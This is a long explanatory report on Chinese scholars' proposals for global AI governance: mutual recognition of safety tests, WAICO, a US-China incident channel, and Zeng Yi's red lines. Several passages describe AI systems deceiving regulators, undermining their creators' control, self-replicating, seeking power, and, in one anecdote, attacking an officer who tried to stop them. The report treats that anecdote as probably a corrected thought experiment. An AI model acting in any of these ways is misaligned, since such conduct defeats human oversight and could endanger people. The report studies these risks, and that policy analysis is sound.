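# Chinese AI policy scholars on global AI safety standards and cooperation: Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan and the scholars' draft AI Law

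## Who the scholars are and how much their words count

Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan are Chinese academics who write about how governments should keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe and how far countries could cooperate on it. Xue works on public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Zeng on AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang on law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Xue argues that countries should accept the results of each other's AI safety tests. Zeng wants red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, to guard against human extinction. In March 2024, Zhang and six co-drafters published the "scholars' draft", an unofficial proposal for an AI law with 96 articles. It sorts AI systems and sets special duties for the most critical ones.

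All three have advised Chinese officials, but advisers cannot make rules, so their statements are hard to interpret. Some foreign readers still treat them as a guide to Chinese intentions. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a Californian research institute that warns about superhuman AI, cites remarks by Xue and Zeng alongside speeches by President Xi Jinping as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Whether the remarks should be used this way depends partly on the posts the scholars hold and partly on how China makes policy.

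### Their posts

Xue has the closest ties to government. As of mid-2026, he is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme. He also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance and sits on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration. The introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a speech translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, lists these posts. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest add that he is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

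Zeng is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation. A conference biography from April 2025, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a member of the national AI governance committee, and an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The national committee appears to be the one Xue chairs. English translators call it a "specialist", "professional" or "expert" committee, so readers can easily mistake one body for several. Zeng still headed Beijing-AISI in March 2026, when the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based international body, also named him co-chair of its AI committee.

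Older biographies of Zhang, such as CERRE's *Zhang Linghan*, place her at her university's Institute of Data Law and list advisory work on legislation about algorithms and online platforms. By July 2026 she headed the university's AI law institute, according to an interview by the Shanghai news site The Paper, which NetEase carried as *法学何为｜张凌寒：法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026).

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023) noted that Zhang was one of only two Chinese experts on it; Zeng was the other. The body delivered its final report in September 2024, so both are former members, although The Paper still addressed Zhang as a UN expert in July 2026. Two newer UN arrangements now cover the same subject. One is a scientific panel, whose membership the General Assembly was due to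 settle on 12 February 2026. China Daily reported that Guterres hoped the panel would help separate science from pseudoscience. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments first held in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

### Tests, standards and laws

Many of these scholars' proposals concern technical arrangements rather than laws. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves unsafely. For example, a tester might ask a model a few hundred questions to find out whether it would help someone make a dangerous chemical, then score the answers. A safety standard is a written specification, which can cover how to run such a test, including which questions to ask, how to score the answers, and perhaps what score is good enough. Standards bodies write these documents, and companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or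 regulator makes them compulsory.

Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's test results. If a laboratory in Shanghai runs the chemical test on a model that its developer wants to sell in Singapore, the authorities in Singapore accept the laboratory's report and do not repeat the test. They need a common standard and trust in the laboratory, but they do not need to share China's laws or its view of what to do with a model that fails. Countries do not currently do this for the most capable models. Xue (2026), in *薛澜：人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, an essay on the state of global AI governance, complains that each country has its own test methods and baselines, so nobody can check one country's verdict on a model against another's.

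A law differs from all of this because a legislature passes it and the state can punish people who break it. China has no single AI law. It governs AI through general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and narrower departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described this arrangement and defended it as a deliberate sequence, with a unified law to come when conditions are ripe. The State Council's plan for 2026 mentions speeding up comprehensive AI legislation.

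Technical guidance ranks below statutes and rules. In September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), which works under the internet regulator, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It contains principles for grading AI risks and a framework for managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The committee has revised the framework every year since 2024, much more often than legislatures usually revise laws. A company does not break the law merely by departing from the framework.

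### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Xue and Zeng are both connected to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its origins go back to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. These are government bodies that test frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) for dangerous abilities. China attended the summit but had no such body. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese experts argued for one at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. China was not among the ten founding members of an international network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco that November.

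Beijing settled on a coalition, which spared it from choosing one institution over the others. The members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

The association began in February 2025, though the MIRI memo gives June 2025, possibly because the Carnegie study came out that month. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association and its website on 6 February. Xue chaired its first public event in Paris on 11 February, as the organisers reported the next day in the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).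 The institute still gave February 2025 as the launch date in July 2026.

Zeng's role in the association is less clear. MIRI counts him among the leadership and cites the Carnegie study, but that study lists him only among "notable figures involved in building" the association. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same authors, goes a little further and names him among the "leaders featured on CnAISDA's website". In February 2025, however, DigiChina found that the website listed ten "experts" without giving their roles or naming a director. So Zeng is a prominent affiliate, and his employer, the Institute of Automation, is a member, but nobody has shown that he holds an office in the association.

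Zeng Yi runs Beijing-AISI, which is separate from CnAISDA and not one of its members. It dates from September 2024, works roughly as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, and appears to test Chinese models.

CnAISDA mainly talks to foreigners. In July 2026, for example, it brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluation methods and mutual recognition, according to the organisers' record, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Unlike the British and American institutes, which run their own tests of frontier models, CnAISDA leaves testing to its members, and as of late 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

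### Do these people shape policy?

One reason to think these scholars influence policy is that academics often serve as the main channels for policy ideas in China, with Tsinghua at the centre, as Singer and colleagues point out. Consistent with this, Xue spoke on AI governance at the China Development Forum in March 2026, in a session moderated by a research director from the State Council's own think tank (China Development Research Foundation, *人工智能治理*, 2026).

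In 2021 the committee Xue chaired published ethical norms that included a call to ensure that AI is always under human control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "ensure that AI is always under human control". The similar wording may reflect Xue's influence, but the committee wrote its norms for the science ministry, so the wording may have been the ministry's as much as Xue's.

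A second match is weaker. The Carnegie paper notes that in April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", two months after CnAISDA's founding document had asked for early-warning thresholds. It says the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. But China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, long before CnAISDA existed. A scholar who uses the same words as an official may have persuaded the official or may be repeating what officials already say.

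CnAISDA is probably the best evidence of the scholars' influence. A small group wanted a national body that could speak to foreign safety institutes, and the government supported one. But it supported only the easier part of the idea. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing mainly wanted a seat in international discussions, and they found no sign that the association had led to rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models at home. A few months later, they wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's international safety commitments had fulfilled them.

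Legislation is a clearer example of advice that has not been adopted. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023, and Zhang's group published its own draft in March 2024. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) covers another expert proposal, which Zhejiang University released in October 2026. None of these is law. Chen Lu (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* that a justice ministry official was still arguing on 2 November 2026 that China should advance AI legislation. A provision in a scholars' draft therefore shows what some well-connected lawyers thought sensible, and perhaps what they thought officials might accept, but not what China has decided.

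Zeng's warnings also need to be read with care. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in spring 2026, he said that there is no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The gap has narrowed now that Xi speaks of preventing loss of control. But Xi asks for laws, monitoring and emergency response, which all depend on control being possible, and Zeng doubts that superintelligence can be controlled.

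### Reading a particular statement

A reader weighing a scholar's statement can start with its audience and what that audience would have to do in response. A Chinese scholar risks fairly little by warning foreigners at a summit. Giving the same warning to Chinese officials, who would have to slow or inspect Chinese companies to act on it, is riskier and is better evidence of what the scholar is prepared to fight for. CnAISDA's website existed only in English in its first year, which suggests it was meant to impress foreigners.

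Language also matters because translation can hide distinctions. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a sentence that seems to be about runaway AI in English may be about hackers or state secrets in the original. Word order can mislead too. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name does the reverse. Carnegie researchers suggest that the English order was a tactful choice for foreign readers. They may be right, but the organisers' English report of the Paris launch uses both orders on one page, so the difference may simply be loose translation.

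Looking for the same claim in both languages helps more. Xue told the Sanders panel, in English, that existing agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". In his Chinese essay of October 2026, he put fragmentation first among the defects of global governance and added that new mechanisms had made it worse. Since he said this to both American politicians and Chinese readers within half a year, it is safe to treat it as his view.

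That essay appeared on the news service of Shandong's state broadcaster, and its middle part praises Xi's four-point proposal on AI governance as a systematic "Chinese solution". Readers can learn almost nothing about Xue from such praise, since nearly any author on that platform would write it. His remarks elsewhere deserve more weight because they are not obligatory slogans. He doubts whether the UN's strict procedures can keep pace with the technology, which is uncomfortable to write when China officially wants the UN at the centre. He also names tasks for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and which began in Shanghai in July 2026.

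Publication in a state outlet shows that editors found a view permissible, but not that the government agrees with it. The English-language Global Times printed Zeng's warning about human extinction in July 2023, so the subject was not taboo. Evidence of the government's agreement has to come from an official text, such as a leader's speech, a State Council plan or a binding rule. Xue has made at least one forecast that such a text could confirm. In October 2026 he expected the official talks between China and the United States to take up, as an early priority, a mechanism for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. If the two governments announce one, that will be some evidence that he knew where policy was heading, but not that he influenced it.

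## Xue Lan: mutual recognition of safety tests and a division of work among institutions

In his essay of 8 October 2026, Xue laid out a plan for moving international AI governance from principles to working institutions. He thinks governments already agree on a good deal, for example that humans should keep control of AI, but lack the means to act on that agreement, including a way to compare safety tests.

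### Why one country's verdict means little in another

Xue complains that AI safety research bodies have split along political lines. He considers the international network of safety institutes, which formed without China, unwelcoming to outsiders. India is preparing a separate network for the Global South. He adds that technology controls and limits on exchange have disrupted joint testing by research institutes that used to work together.

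The tests have diverged too. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that a model refuses almost every request for help with a dangerous pathogen, while a British laboratory reports that the same model's refusals are easy to get round. The laboratories may have asked different questions, or one may have spent an afternoon trying to get round the refusals and the other a month. Without a common method, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the model or measured different things.

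Xue considers this urgent because models such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, can find serious software security flaws on their own. He writes that such models have made the shortage of shared tests a question of survival.

Xue traces the problem to a missing layer of institutions. The United Nations has legitimacy but is slow to carry out decisions. The international AI summits set agendas but bind nobody. Companies that regulate themselves can adapt quickly but do not answer to the public. Xue wants a body that combines legitimacy with the ability to act, and he calls the founding of WAICO an important step towards one.

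He had made a related argument in a conversation with two other scholars in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, which Tracking People's Daily translated in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. He argued that the UN, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and individual countries all write AI rules without anyone coordinating them, so countries face a "maze of rules" that costs a lot to follow and achieves little. Xue mentions the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in September 2025, and wants governments to set up a UN dialogue that first met in July 2026, so the conversation must have taken place between those dates.

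The maze is a burden for a small country with a handful of AI specialists. It does much less to explain why the United States and China, which have plenty of experts, do not accept each other's tests. Their problem, as Xue said in the same conversation, is trust, because the leading countries deal with each other as competitors.

### Who would do what

Xue's plan has WAICO start with a technical framework for mutual recognition of safety evaluations and large-scale training in the use of open-source models. The training would build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese models. He chose mutual recognition because he thinks countries broadly agree on it and can keep the politics manageable. Useful results would earn WAICO credibility and attract more members.

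The United States and China would meanwhile set up a mechanism for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. Xue calls this technical and non-political, and thinks it could create a minimum of strategic trust. The two countries could then discuss harder subjects, such as how to manage their competition.

He would divide the remaining work according to what each institution does well. The UN would focus on capacity building, or helping poorer countries get the skills and equipment to use AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and national research institutes would align technical standards and tests. Great powers would settle the most sensitive matters between themselves or in small groups.

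Xue calls for "interface rules" between the layers, warning that without them the layers will only make fragmentation worse. Such rules would settle, for example, how a UN process comes to recognise a testing standard written by ISO, or how a deal between great powers becomes a rule for everyone. Xue does not propose any specific rules. One might be a UN resolution advising governments to require a particular ISO test before they use a model to run a power grid.

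Xue's division of work needs such an interface because he assigns mutual recognition to both WAICO and the standards bodies. The two assignments are compatible if ISO and the research institutes write the test methods and WAICO's members then agree to accept the results, though Xue does not spell this out.

He is clearer about which dangers should come first:

- the use of AI to design or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
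- AI attacks on critical infrastructure
- loss of human control over AI

He wants these to be the subjects of WAICO's first working groups. In a *People's Daily* interview from the end of July 2026, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he sorted AI risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He called loss of control the most concerning. Weapons and infrastructure attacks belong mostly to the first category, and the October list leaves out systemic risk. That is sensible for a programme built on testing, because questioning a model can show whether it will help design a nerve agent, but not how millions of copies will affect employment.

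### Agile governance

Xue prefers a rough mechanism now to a perfect one later, an approach he calls agile governance. He explained it to US Senator Bernie Sanders at the panel on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, and his institute published the transcript as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He argued that because rules always lag behind technology, regulators should act quickly, accept some holes and repair them later, rather than try to be accurate and comprehensive every time. He also said that governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and deal with risks together, and that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public.

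The case for regulators working with companies is that each may lack knowledge the other has. In spring 2024 remarks translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), Xue said that companies may not know what regulators worry about most, while regulators may not understand what new technology could do. Fining companies for every flaw they reveal would also give them good reason not to report flaws.

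Xue's example of the method is China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. He told Sanders that China updates such regulations from time to time. He also counted companies' voluntary safety commitments as part of the Chinese system. That part looks weak, given the finding in AI Frontiers that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by late 2025. Xue's exception for clear dangers would allow harsher treatment of a company that ignored, say, a biological weapons risk. But he did not tell Sanders who decides when a danger is clear, and whether a danger is clear is often the main dispute about a new technology.

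### What he says to different audiences

In Washington, Xue rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race, arguing that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries in the lead. He said the real race is among companies to offer better models while keeping the risks to society low. He named AI safety as a shared interest: "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

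Three months later, in the *People's Daily* interview, he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on AI governance for now, and that this made China's leadership more important. In the harsher October essay, Xue writes that the technologically leading countries use export controls and exclusive alliances to lock others out, and disguise this blockade with the language of governance. He does not name the United States there, but the "full-stack" AI export strategy he criticises is American. Yet later in the essay he calls agreement among great powers the foundation of global governance and hopes that Washington and Beijing will find common ground.

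A sympathetic reader can reconcile these statements, since someone could think that American policy is harmful, that it will not improve soon, and that nothing important will work without the United States. Still, each audience heard the part it would most easily accept. Sanders's audience heard little about export controls, and readers of the *People's Daily* did not hear that the race is a false story.

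His practical proposals change much less with his audience than his tone does. He told Sanders that the two countries could work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols. In the earlier conversation in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, he had asked countries to develop safety technologies jointly, write unified standards and set up emergency coordination.

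In 2024 he was already telling Chinese audiences that the many organisations involved in AI governance overlap and have no hierarchy. He was also criticising American technology controls while calling for cooperation with the United States. In May 2024 he joined the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, in a *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks. His university publicised the article in Chinese in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), so his worry about loss of control was not meant only for foreigners.

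### Could governments accept each other's tests?

Mutual recognition requires less of governments than the unified standards Xue called for earlier, because laboratories can keep somewhat different tests as long as each government considers the other's tests good enough.

Governments already recognize each other's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Its members include the United States and many of its allies, yet in 2014 they lowered the highest level of scrutiny at which they generally have to accept each other's certificates. If friendly governments hesitate to rely on each other's most demanding evaluations of ordinary software, rivals will be more hesitant to rely on each other's tests of frontier AI.

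Shared testing methods are especially hard to establish for the dangers Xue wants to start with. To test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, experts need difficult questions and correct answers, and the answers are themselves dangerous. Publishing the questions would also let a developer train a model to pass. Tests for nuclear weapons are even harder to share, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret even from allies. Countries may well agree most firmly about these dangers, as Xue says, but laboratories can show each other the least about them. His claim that recognition is politically manageable looks too hopeful here, and elsewhere in the same essay he describes AI safety as highly sensitive politically.

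Access to models is another obstacle, mainly for Chinese laboratories. Many Chinese models have publicly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a foreign laboratory can download and test them without permission. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so a Chinese laboratory would need the company's consent, and probably the US government's, to test one of their models with its safeguards removed. A trial of mutual recognition could therefore begin with open Chinese models. Laboratories in two countries would test the same model separately and compare their reports before any government relied on the results.

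Even with better testing methods, governments would have reasons to distrust each other's results. A laboratory may feel pressure from a government that wants its companies to sell abroad. A government that learns a model is good at hacking may prefer to use the ability and keep quiet. American officials would have much more reason to believe a Chinese laboratory's report that a Chinese model was dangerous than a report that it was safe, because the laboratory gains nothing by reporting danger. For weapons and hacking, governments will probably keep doing their own tests and treat foreign results as warnings.

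Agile governance also makes mutual recognition harder, because Xue wants regulators to revise their rules often, while recognition depends on two sets of tests staying comparable. Each time one country changes a test, the other has to check again whether it still accepts the results. The two ideas can coexist if the countries revise their tests together, but this brings them back towards the unified standards that mutual recognition was supposed to make unnecessary.

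### Does WAICO join the camps or add one?

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 12 of the signatories are in Asia and 10 in Africa, and the others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The United States did not sign. Xue writes that eight more countries have since joined.

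*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) described WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Xue rejects this. In the July interview, he called the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas a "complete misconception". He said the UN has the legitimacy that comes with 193 member states, and WAICO complements it by turning ideas into concrete action.

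Chinese officials take the same position. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, called the UN the main channel for governing AI and listed WAICO among the public goods that China provides. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the founding agreement makes WAICO an independent organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, so he evidently did not regard it as hostile to the UN.

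This answers the worry about the UN, but the split Xue describes in safety testing is between the safety institutes. WAICO could easily become another camp there, alongside the existing network and the one India is planning.

Recognition inside WAICO would not be very mutual either. Xue said in July that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop models at the frontier. If so, WAICO's other members would mostly be accepting Chinese reports on Chinese models. Those reports could still help them. Ethiopia is a founding member, and Xue's interviewer had met an Ethiopian representative who valued Chinese AI because it could support Amharic. A government in that position needs to know whether a model is safe but may have no laboratory to test it, so it would be relying on safety tests from the same country that supplies the model.

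WAICO's effect on fragmentation therefore depends mostly on countries outside it. It would connect the camps if laboratories in Britain or Japan helped to write its methods and accepted the results. If only its members accepted the results, WAICO would add another set of tests that non-members could not check.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American part of Xue's plan has moved faster. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the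 talks. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua published China's account, which matched the American one, on 26 September in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

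The channel Xue forecast thus existed on paper before his essay appeared, but he probably wrote the forecast earlier. He describes a meeting between the two presidents as imminent and the first round of talks as still to come, which fits mid-September. He could have meant the presidents' November meeting, but then he would have left out the September summit. His forecast was broadly right, but it is weak evidence of inside knowledge because the Americans made the proposal, and the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had already reported that they meant to raise AI cyberattacks and the sharing of threat information.

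The agreed channel is also narrower than the one Xue wants. He asks for notice of risks, which could include a worrying test result for an unreleased model, but the two governments agreed to talk about incidents, after something has already gone wrong. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

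Bessent came closer to Xue's idea about tests on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would not commit either government to accept the other's results, but it would at least show each how the other tests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions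 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump's position leaves room for bilateral deals of this sort but very little for the next step in Xue's plan, which is to turn such deals into rules for other countries.

American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. Xue may be right that warning another country about a dangerous model is a technical matter, but the two governments held their first talks about it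 through their trade negotiators, so a quarrel over chips or tariffs could easily interrupt this new channel.

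## Zeng Yi: red lines against extinction risk and the role of the United Nations

Zeng Yi starts from the danger of AI and asks what people should never allow an AI system to do, whereas Xue starts from the tests that governments might agree on. In March 2023, Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Later that year he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI lists both signatures.

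### How AI could threaten human survival

On 18 July 2023 Zeng took this warning to the UN Security Council. He gave one reason for the short term and another for the long term, according to the text in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

In the short term, he said, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the AI has no understanding of life or death. He did not explain to the council how this could kill everyone. He gave part of an explanation to Senator Sanders's panel, which met in Washington on the evening of 29 April 2026, already 30 April in Beijing (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). Zeng thinks today's AI only processes information, and he fears that people will believe it understands them.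 In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he says people could lose control by handing a decision to AI, or by no longer being able to tell when and how to step in, partly because the system works too fast.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which such a mistake could kill huge numbers of people. Zeng told the Security Council that humans must always make the final decision to use them. He also said that human control of AI weapons must be sufficient and effective, without overloading the person in charge. An officer who has to approve a strike every few seconds, for example, does not have effective control.

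Another of his examples is less reliable. In a November 2025 lecture, summarised in *Zeng Yi* by Peking University's Yenching Academy, he described a military AI that was ordered to eliminate targets at all costs and tried to attack the officer who wanted to stop it. Zeng called this a true case, but it closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then corrected, explaining that it was a thought experiment. If that was Zeng's source, the attack never happened, even in a simulation.

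His long-term reason concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He told the council that humans have not given it any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so may take decades. In a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said it would see humans as humans see ants. People can destroy an ants' nest while building a road without hating ants. But indifference is dangerous only if the superintelligence also has a goal that people stand in the way of. Zeng mentioned competition for resources in that interview, but as something "many people believe".

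He puts more weight on what AI learns from people. His institute found 94 classes of AI safety threat while working on a test suite called ForesightSafety Bench, and he told Sanders that each has a counterpart in human society. He calls AI a mirror, and thinks people who treat other animals badly have little reason to expect kindness from a stronger mind. This reasonably explains why a chatbot trained on human writing might manipulate someone. It explains less about AI that learns by trial and error, which can find harmful ways to reach its goal without any human example. The 94 matches are also weak evidence for his view, because threats that people have thought of will naturally resemble things people do.

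### The red lines he signed in Beijing

Zeng has endorsed specific limits on AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants recommended setting red lines and requiring developers to shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it, according to the statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

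The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, drew the lines. The 24 signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Xue and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
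- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

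Six months later, in Venice, Zeng signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which proposed a way to enforce the red lines. The statement says that developers of frontier models must demonstrate to authorities in their own country that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set standards for checking that each country enforces this requirement, and countries could close their markets to those who do not comply.

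The Venice plan is the best answer Zeng has endorsed to the complaint that red lines bind no one. Companies would carry the burden of proof and could lose customers if they failed to meet it. But a regulator applying the plan would need to know where each line runs, and the Beijing wording relies on vague words like "unduly" and "substantially". Even the rule on self-improvement is unclear because, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out, nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. If an AI makes two hundred changes to the code that will train its successor, and an engineer glances at them and clicks "approve", the engineer has explicitly approved the improvement without understanding any of it.

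Developers would also struggle to prove that a system will not do something, since a test can only show that it did not do it that time. Zeng made a similar point to Sanders, arguing from the work of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that provably 100% safe AI may be impossible. Their results only rule out a single method that settles every question about every program, so a proof about a particular program may still be possible. But nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large AI model, so in practice a developer could only show that the model is very unlikely to cross a line. Somebody would then have to decide how unlikely is enough, and Zeng has not suggested a figure.

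In July 2025, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai warned that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This behaviour is close to what the Beijing red line on deception prohibits, and under the Oxford proposal it might have been grounds for a shutdown. The scientists instead asked for compulsory safety evaluations and "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate the checking. By adding "verifiable", they accepted much of the objection. IDAIS lists Zeng as a signatory of its first three statements but not of this one, although its list for Shanghai looks incomplete.

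Chinese officials have voiced the same concern but have not adopted the prohibition. In its September 2026 framework, TC260 warned that AI is starting to improve itself recursively, but it only called for attention and vigilance. Experts have not agreed on exact red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas that participants at a meeting in Athens wanted red lines to cover, but notes that not everyone supported the specific lines.

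### Four red lines of his own

In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the Beijing list a first step but "somewhat ad hoc", because no theory explains why it has these five red lines and not others. They also think existing rules, such as the European Union's AI Act and China's ethics reviews, deal with particular harms and may miss threats to human existence.

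Their definition builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. They rate a risk by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people, and how long life takes to return to normal. An existential risk ranks highest on all three scales, while a mild flu that everyone catches in one winter would rank highest only on the first.

The paper covers only catastrophes that AI causes directly. If a country launched nuclear strikes to stop its rivals' AI programmes, the paper would not count this as an AI-induced risk. This keeps the theory simple, but it leaves out a danger that international cooperation is supposed to reduce and that rules about the behaviour of AI systems would not prevent.

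The authors then divide a catastrophe into three stages: something triggers a failure, the AI starts to cause harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens everyone. Red lines should remove likely triggers, help people react quickly to a failure, and slow the spread. From this, they derive four red lines.

| Proposed red line | Beijing lines it absorbs | What the authors leave open |
|---|---|---|
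| AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight | Deception, power seeking | Which decisions are "critical" enough to need oversight |
| AI must not help anyone act against masses of people without their consent | None | When a society has given its approval |
| AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or the environment without human permission | Cyberattacks, partly power seeking | Harm within the rules, such as mass influence through social media |
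| AI must not independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity | Self-replication and self-improvement, help with weapons | Which technologies these are |

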